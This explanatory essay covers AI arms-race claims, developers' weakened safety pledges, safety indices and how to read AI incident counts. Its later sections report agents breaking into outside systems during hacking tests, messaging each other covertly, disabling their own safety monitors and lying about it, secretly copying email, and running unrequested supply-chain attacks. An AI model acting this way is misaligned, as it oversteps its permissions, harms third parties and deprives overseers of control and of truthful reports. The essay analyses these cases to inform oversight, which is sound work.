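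*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, includes the argument that the arms-race framing can become true even if it is inaccurate at first. If Chinese leaders conclude that America is trying to gain permanent dominance, they may start the programme that Americans accused them of having. A claim that was false in 2025 could then be true in 2030, partly because people acted on it.

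The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also paid for some of the think-tank work that shaped Biden's policy. Abiri teaches at Peking University. A reader who dismisses Wang because he sold software to the Pentagon would have to dismiss these critics as well, which would leave very few sources. An interest is a reason to check a claim against the evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

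### The missile gap

The best-known false alarm of this kind began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed that its rockets could probably reach America. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The United States had no plans to build so many so quickly, and the expected difference became known as the missile gap.

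By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, at most a twentieth of the forecast. Later evidence suggests the real number was about four. By that September, America had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

Several groups gained from the forecast of a missile gap. John F. Kennedy used it to attack the Eisenhower administration in the Senate in 1958 and again in his presidential campaign of 1960. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, produced the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced lower ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to appear ahead and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. For a time, he and the American politicians who wanted their country to look behind supported the same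 false claim.

Most of these people weren't simply lying. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and nobody in Washington could rule out hidden launch sites. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to, but public debate turned it into a prediction of what they would build. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing the secret flights. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House denied that he had reached any such conclusion. The administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

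People often make the same inference about China's AI, from what the country could do to what it will do. China has enough electricity for a huge building programme and might concentrate its chips in one project, but this isn't evidence that it has started to do either. One important difference from 1958 is that outsiders can test released Chinese models within days, so an error about their present level shouldn't last for years. Secret projects and unreleased models are harder to assess, so a mistake like the missile gap is still possible there.

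### Memory chips in the 1980s

An equally self-interested warning about memory chips turned out to be right. In the late 1970s, American companies had about 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. By 1986 they had about 20 percent and Japanese companies had around 75. Intel, which had made the first commercially successful DRAM chip, left the business in 1985.

American chipmakers asked their government for help that year. They accused Japanese companies of selling chips below cost and Japan of keeping foreign chips out. They had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but sales figures confirmed that they had lost market share, and American investigators found that Japanese companies had been selling memory at unfairly low prices. The two governments signed an agreement in 1986, and the following year American chipmakers founded a research consortium, Sematech,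 which received about $100 million a year in public money.

The chipmakers were right about the decline in memory, but their remedy didn't reverse it. After the agreement, memory prices rose for American computer makers, who had also bought the cheap Japanese chips. America never regained its position in memory, where South Korean companies overtook the Japanese in the 1990s. American companies did regain first place in the chip industry as a whole by 1993, mostly because they led in microprocessors, so people who had predicted the end of the industry from the loss of memory were wrong.

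The alarm about memory was easier to check than the missile gap, because market share was a public number that both sides accepted. The missile gap was a forecast about a secret programme, and the organisations with the best access to the evidence were competing for money. Reports about AI companies' market share or test scores are more like the memory case, while a claim about what Beijing will do once it has AGI is more like the missile gap.

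### What an interested claim is worth

The value of a statement as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make it if it were true:

> odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a chip seller would say that export limits are failing 95 percent of the time if they were failing, and 80 percent of the time if they weren't. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1.19, so a reader who started with even odds should end at 54 percent. The statement is very weak evidence, even if the seller is sincere and correct. Suppose also that a company would admit to falling behind 20 percent of the time if it were true, and 2 percent of the time if it weren't. That ratio is 10, so the same reader should end at 91 percent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

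Statements against the speaker's own interest therefore deserve more weight. In January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with America might be widening. His company had sold shares to the public only days before, so he had good reason to sound optimistic. Epoch AI's scores for late 2025 supported his claim. Fidji Simo's admission that OpenAI had fallen behind was valuable because it also went against her interest.

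Whether a claim serves the speaker's interests isn't always obvious. At a debate that IT Brief New Zealand covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the chief executive of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark hurts his side because it gives American officials a reason to keep the bans. But it also gives DeepSeek an excuse for being behind, and it might persuade Beijing to help. It is good evidence that a lack of chips limited DeepSeek, but poor evidence about start-ups with less money.

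The other safeguard is to choose the measure before the result is known, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also has interests, but its method left it less room to act on them.

Nvidia and Anthropic could test their disagreement about chip export controls by each saying in advance what they expect to happen. If the controls stay in force and the ratio of American to Chinese production of AI computing power falls from about 50 to 10 by 2029, Huang's warning that the controls help Chinese chipmakers will look much stronger. If the ratio stays near 50, Amodei's case for the controls will look much stronger. A fall wouldn't prove that the controls had caused it, because China might have built up its chip industry without them.

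## Are AI developers weakening their safety commitments?

The largest American AI developers have weakened one important kind of commitment, the promise to stop on their own if their safeguards can't keep up with their models. Over the same period, they began to publish more about the risks of their models, and lawmakers turned some of the developers' promises into legal duties. Published grades for safety and transparency have also fallen, but much of the drop comes from changes in which companies the graders include.

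The strongest version of this claim is that developers made specific promises when they were easy to keep, then delayed or dropped them when powerful models and strong rivals made them hard to keep.

### The record since 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had an interest in OpenAI looking careless, but his complaint about computing power concerned a promise of a specific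 amount.

System cards are easier to check, because anyone can compare a model's release date with its card's. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later, so the model had no card for almost all the time it led the ECI. Google said this was because the release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model in July. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

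All four cases come from a few months of 2025, so they show that developers broke or stretched their promises, but not that the problem was growing. Even a system card published on the day of release does not address risks that arise earlier, while only employees have the model. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI.

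The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges in their safety frameworks to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

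The same four companies also reversed bans between 2024 and 2026 on military uses of their models. But Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, which it feared could include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Giving up the contract is better evidence of commitment than a published policy because it cost the company money.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

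Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matters more than most because it was the first and others copied it. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. In its announcement, Anthropic said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its development got ahead of its safety procedures.

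Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute describes what remains as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. The old pledge depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready, but a pause now also depends on how its managers judge the competition, which outsiders will find much harder to check.

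Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It also thought no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but gave his personal view, added a defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to its commitments.

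GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It says that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index was harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Karnofsky is right about the text, but his point mostly shows that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Employees, customers and regulators find it easier to trust a company that seems to have bound itself, and Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years. But if Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge under pressure, it is better for everyone to know this before an emergency. The change is still a real loss, because the old policy's only penalty was the embarrassment of breaking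 a clear public promise.

Anthropic had also loosened the policy before. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders that its protections against model theft had to withstand. But in practice, when it released the model, it applied stricter safeguards than it had for any earlier model, although it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed them.

### What developers and lawmakers have added

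Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for its safety work, and a Risk Report explains which dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards address them. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. Both goals were about starting or finishing work, so meeting them is little evidence yet of whether Anthropic's models have become safer.

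Outside checks on the Risk Reports have become somewhat stronger. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company fix mistakes, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to track what the company has promised.

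In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to the news agency ANI, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could remedy a serious weakness in current testing. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some outside testers took money from the developers they tested. Evaluators inside the company could also examine models before employees start using them widely. How much the pledges are worth depends on who pays the evaluators, what happens if a company ignores them, and whether they can publish unfavorable findings without permission.

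Laws now require some of the same practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model no later than its release. A reporting delay like Google's in 2025 could now be illegal, although the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for evaluation, and a company might argue that an "experimental" model qualifies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. Wan and colleagues note that European Union duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026.

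| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause pledge in the old Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | The company could revise it |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic | The company sets the goals and marks its own progress |
| Risk Reports | Anthropic, with reviews that its trust can request | Reviewers can't impose a penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies that made the pledges | A public pledge gives outsiders no power to insist on access |
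| Framework under SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company writes the framework and can change it |
| Duties under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Much of the information goes to the regulator, not the public |

Under SB 53, a developer risks penalties if it breaks its published framework, but it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so dropping the pause pledge didn't by itself break the law.

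SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every six and a half minutes at its November run rate of $81 billion a year. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2.4 billion at the same rate. European law is therefore a much stronger deterrent, provided that the Commission is willing to impose large fines.

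### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff gather the evidence for the AI Safety Index, and outside experts grade the companies. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They worked from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded the domains in their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

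IEEE Spectrum covered the first edition, and a forum post called *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes that coverage. Hardin (2025) announced the second edition, and Cumming (2025) announced the third in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

| Edition | Companies | Highest grade | Failing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C | Meta |
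| July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ | DeepSeek and Zhipu |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic and OpenAI, C+ | None |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI |

The rise from no failing grades in the previous edition to three in this one may overstate the decline. One of the three went to Mistral, a French developer new to the index, and another to xAI, whose score of 0.65 was only 0.05 short of a D-. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may have been tiny. It scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the report still lists its grade as a C+.

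The Future of Life Institute's summary gives the December grades only as letters, but each letter covers a range of scores, which allows a rough comparison. A D, for example, covers scores from 1.0 up to 1.3. These ranges imply that the eight companies in both editions averaged at least 1.41 in December. They averaged 1.39 in July, so their average fell by between 0.02 and 0.35 points. Adding Mistral lowered the overall average by another 0.12. The criteria were nearly the same, with 35 of the 37 indicators carried over.

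Most of the definite losses were at companies that already had poor grades. Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek together lost at least a full point, while Meta rose from D to D+. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have contributed to xAI's fall, because reviewers cited reports that Grok had made sexual images of minors.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's overall grades didn't change, even though reviewers criticised both for retreating from their pause pledges. Anthropic's safety framework has the highest grade, a B-, because it is still more detailed than its rivals' and provides for outside review. A grade measures how good a framework is now, so readers can't tell from it whether the framework used to be better.

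Some reviewers doubt that even good frameworks would be enough. The lowest grades are for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported the poor results in this domain in December, and in July no company did better than a D+. These low grades are little evidence of recent weakening, because the companies have never had plans that satisfied the panel.

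### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, energy use and risks. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. In 2025, two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies on every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

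The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress on transparency has deteriorated. But only nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and their scores tell a less simple story:

| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 40.7 | −17.3 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
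| Seven of the nine that prepared their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 51.8 | 38.3 | −13.5 |

Only about a third of the apparent fall remains when the comparison is limited to companies included both times. About half of the apparent fall comes from the addition of four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The rest comes from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

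The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, but in 2025 Anthropic and Mistral didn't, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Reports the researchers prepared scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because companies can reveal things that outsiders can't find. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the fall is less than two points.

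That small change averages out large differences between companies. IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. The decline for the four large developers in the last row of the table is almost as big as the headline figure. Anyone interested in frontier companies therefore has more reason to worry than the nine-company average suggests.

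None of these comparisons holds the criteria constant. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the researchers made many others stricter. A company could therefore disclose the same information as in 2024 and still lose points. Wan and colleagues don't report scores for the nine unchanged indicators in their main results, so readers can't tell from the published averages how much of any decline came from tougher criteria and how much from companies disclosing less.

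Some companies did disclose less than before. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had reported both the number and the type of chips it used in training, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type. AI21 Labs, which makes the language model Jamba, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Some of the decline is therefore real, but the averages don't show how much.

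Less transparency doesn't always mean less safety, since a developer can hide its energy use and still test its models carefully. According to the index's section on risk, which is more relevant here, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. IBM's overall score of 95 was the highest in the index's history. The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which it says did not affect the scores.

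### What the grades miss

Both indices depend heavily on what companies publish, and a company may not follow its published policies. The Future of Life Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Reviewers for its report thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies. The indices can also underrate a company that does careful work without describing it. The institute doesn't try to judge how well companies protect their models from theft, for example, because they rarely disclose this.

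Graders also tend to score a company that doesn't disclose its safety practices as if it had none. DeepSeek has no published safety framework and didn't answer the survey, so it gets an F whether or not it has internal rules. This is a fair way to measure transparency, but in an index of safety it can make a secretive company look careless. Still, a company that wants the public's trust has to give people some reason to trust it.

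An unchanged safeguard can become inadequate as models grow stronger. Suppose that a filter stops 99 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and that the model's help leads to a successful attack in 1 percent of the cases that get through. One malicious request in 10,000 then succeeds. If a later model behind the same filter leads to a successful attack in 20 percent of those cases, one request in 500 succeeds. The risk has grown twentyfold, even though the company has not weakened a promise or removed a protection. Expert graders may notice this and lower the company's grade, but its score will stay the same on a checklist that only covers whether the filter exists.

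Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in July 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what the AI Safety Index captured. That may well be true, but the company could answer much of the criticism by letting outsiders check. Google told the transparency researchers that disclosing details of its computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic described the information for 27 indicators as proprietary. Such reasons are plausible for withholding details of a model's design, but much less plausible for withholding the results of safety tests, which other companies publish.

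Ten companies declined to take part in the transparency index or didn't reply. One said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

Another objection to the AI Safety Index concerns two of its indicators. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. The other records whether the company answered the institute's survey. These indicators are a small part of the index, and the experts can give them little weight. But a company could reasonably reject the ban and still run a careful laboratory, so its position on the statement belongs in a separate table from its safety practices.

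## Do more reported incidents mean that AI systems are getting less safe?

More reported incidents don't by themselves mean that AI systems are getting less safe, because the number also rises when more people use AI, when developers look harder for problems and when they publish more of what they find. Tests that put successive models in the same situation are better evidence, but there are fewer of them. Such tests from 2026 suggest that the newest models can do more damage than their predecessors under weak restrictions.

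### What the databases count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 AI incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI. The number had grown at a similar rate the year before. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported a 56.4 percent increase for 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The archive held a little over 750 incidents from all years when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and the 2025 total is almost half that number.

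An incident enters the AI Incident Database when someone submits a public source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an editor decides it qualifies. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A chatbot's false answer usually doesn't count if nobody relies on it, but a motion with invented citations counts once a lawyer files it. Ten articles about one event count as ten reports but one incident. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

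These rules leave room for judgment. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot's own safeguard shuts it down. Editors can record a campaign with many victims as a single incident, or add separate incidents for victims whose cases have their own dates and documents. The criteria also change over time, because the AI Incident Database keeps adding rules for accepting and rejecting reports.

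Other organisations count differently and get very different totals. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, according to AI News. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts cases in which people lost control of an AI system. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the centre found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. The total for those 30 days, about 339, is nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for all kinds of harm in a year.

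The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), is about a reorganisation at OpenAI, which may matter for safety but isn't an injury or a break-in. The British count's previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, so the August figure was only 8 percent higher, and it covered weeks when a spectacular case had people looking for others.

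### The agent incidents of 2026

In that case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who handled a related failure in early July didn't know how significant those sightings were and let the tests resume. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

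Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the next case: roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. Researchers then traced agents to more websites, and Fortune (2026) described the activity as more widespread than people had believed. One agent got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign of patient records. Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that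 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* compares similar cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their models got into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had worked around restrictions. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all run their tests with the same contractor, Irregular, so the organisations affected (three in Anthropic's case, three in Google's and one in Meta's, or up to seven in total) are not independent signs of trouble. The incidents were still not harmless, since the models attacked real companies once they had the chance.

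The table compares how each case became public. The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Case | Who made it public | How soon | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 and 8 days after the break-in ended | OpenAI's, plus a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research |
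| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it a day later | The researchers', from the wiki's edit history |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to four months after the tests | Anthropic's |
| Google's models in three companies' systems | Google | Some time after a test in May | Google's |
| Meta's model in one company's systems | The Information, in August | Unclear | The Information's, which Meta confirmed |

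Outside scrutiny was strongest in the Hugging Face case. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation. For the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own accounts. Meta hasn't named the company whose systems its model changed or explained what changed.

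More disclosures followed in the autumn. On 9 October Anthropic reported that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). On 20 October OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal programming work earlier that month, and that one had denied it. The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (The Korea Times, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). In November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this would probably not count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules.

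### Why reports can rise while systems get safer

A reported incident has to happen, someone has to notice it, and someone has to make it public. Four quantities therefore determine the number of reports:

> reported incidents = use × incidents per use × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

In this invented example, the incident rate halves while use grows fivefold. The last column also doubles the chance of disclosure.

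| | First year | Second year | Second year, with more disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI | 100 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Share that someone detects | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those that become public | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 250 | 500 |

The number of real incidents grows from 1,000 to 2,500, although each task has become half as risky. Reports also rise 2.5 times, or fivefold with more openness, and a headline could describe the fivefold rise as a fivefold increase in danger. Someone who worries about total harm has good reason to worry more in the second year, even though there is less reason than before to worry about giving AI a particular task.

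The same reasoning applies to the real figures. If use grew by more than 55 percent in 2025 and the chances of detection and disclosure stayed the same, incidents per use fell. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the higher counts to wider deployment, which is plausible, but nobody has a good measure of use. The number of users is a poor measure because a single request to an agent can now set off hundreds of actions. Airlines, by contrast, know how far they fly their passengers, so the AI Incident Database can report that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a similar measure of use.

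Detection and disclosure clearly changed in 2026. The number of organisations known to have had trouble with OpenAI's agents rose from one to more than 100 in about ten weeks, as outsiders searched the web and OpenAI reviewed what its agents had done. Much of that activity had already happened by July, but it was unlikely to be detected before anyone looked for it. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said on 15 October that AI developers' agents had entered Indian organisations' systems and that none of the victims had noticed, according to Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. The agency learned of the cases only because the developers volunteered them.

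New reporting rules may not make the public figures much more complete. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the European Union's code for AI developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to the authorities, not the public. The wiki posts fit none of the categories well, so the code might not have required a report.

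The formula also assumes that every report is true, but people who expect AI incidents may blame AI for ordinary faults. In November 2026, after computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

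### Why the most open developer can look the worst

Incident counts are even less reliable for comparing companies. Suppose that two developers' models each carry out 100 million tasks. Developer A has 5 incidents per million tasks, detects 80 percent of them and discloses 90 percent of those. Developer B has 20 per million, detects 20 percent and discloses 10 percent of those:

> A: 500 incidents × 0.8 × 0.9 = 360 reported
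>
> B: 2,000 incidents × 0.2 × 0.1 = 40 reported

Company A's report count makes it appear nine times as dangerous as company B, but A is actually four times as safe. If the public punishes A for its 360 reports, both companies will learn to look for incidents less often and publish fewer of those they find.

In October and November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had lied about its monitor and that some scripts had never run. A secretive company could easily have withheld this, so the disclosures should count somewhat in OpenAI's favour. But a long list of incidents doesn't prove that a company is open. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until outsiders had published it, and its agents may have caused more trouble than its rivals' agents. The published figures can't show whether they did, because nobody outside the companies knows how hard each one looked for incidents.

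Even when an independent tester counts incidents, comparing models requires knowing how many attempts each one had. In August, AISI recorded 19 actions in which models tried to get results through social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. Hindustan Times doesn't report how many attempts each model had. If they had the same number, Mythos 5 used social engineering far more often, but if Mythos 5 had eight or nine times as many, the rates were about the same.

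### Evidence that does not depend on counts

Rates are better evidence than counts, especially when the conditions stay the same. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used automated monitors to examine the written reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. Unauthorised messages between agents and complex forms of cheating became more frequent as the run went on. Greater use can't explain the increase, because OpenAI measured the rate of the behaviour, not the total number of cases. The training had reinforced some of the cheating. But OpenAI chose this run because of what happened afterwards, so it may not be typical.

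The same investigation shows how much a rate depends on the task. In the hacking test that led to the break-in, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board:

> (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The agents also worked with unusually weak safeguards and put far more effort than usual into each task. A model that behaves badly under these conditions may behave well when an office worker asks it to edit a spreadsheet, so the test results don't necessarily apply to everyday use.

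AISI compared two successive OpenAI models under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack involved tampering with software that others rely on. The tests took place in a simulation, and OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters for Astra.

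This is the clearest published sign of a decline in safety between two models, but the result reflects both a model's willingness to attempt the attack and its skill at carrying it out. If both models attempted the attack in 30 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts and Astra in 97 percent. Astra would then be more skilled but no more willing to attack. The distinction hardly matters to a potential victim, since the attack succeeds more than four times as often either way. It does matter to a developer choosing a remedy, because training a model to respect limits is meant to reduce its willingness to attack, while restricting what it can reach limits what it can do with its skill.

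OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. A model's reasoning is one of the main places where a developer can see it planning to break a rule, and OpenAI relied on it to reconstruct the Hugging Face case. Less readable reasoning lowers the chance of detection in the formula above. If nothing else changed, the number of reported incidents would fall even though the developer knew less about what its model was doing.

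Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change is small, and the rating is the company's judgment of its own product, not a measurement. The increase could reflect a more capable model, weaker safeguards or greater caution after a summer of incidents. Still, reporting a higher risk goes against the company's interest, so the rating deserves more weight than a claim that its latest model is the safest yet.

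### Chinese and American models

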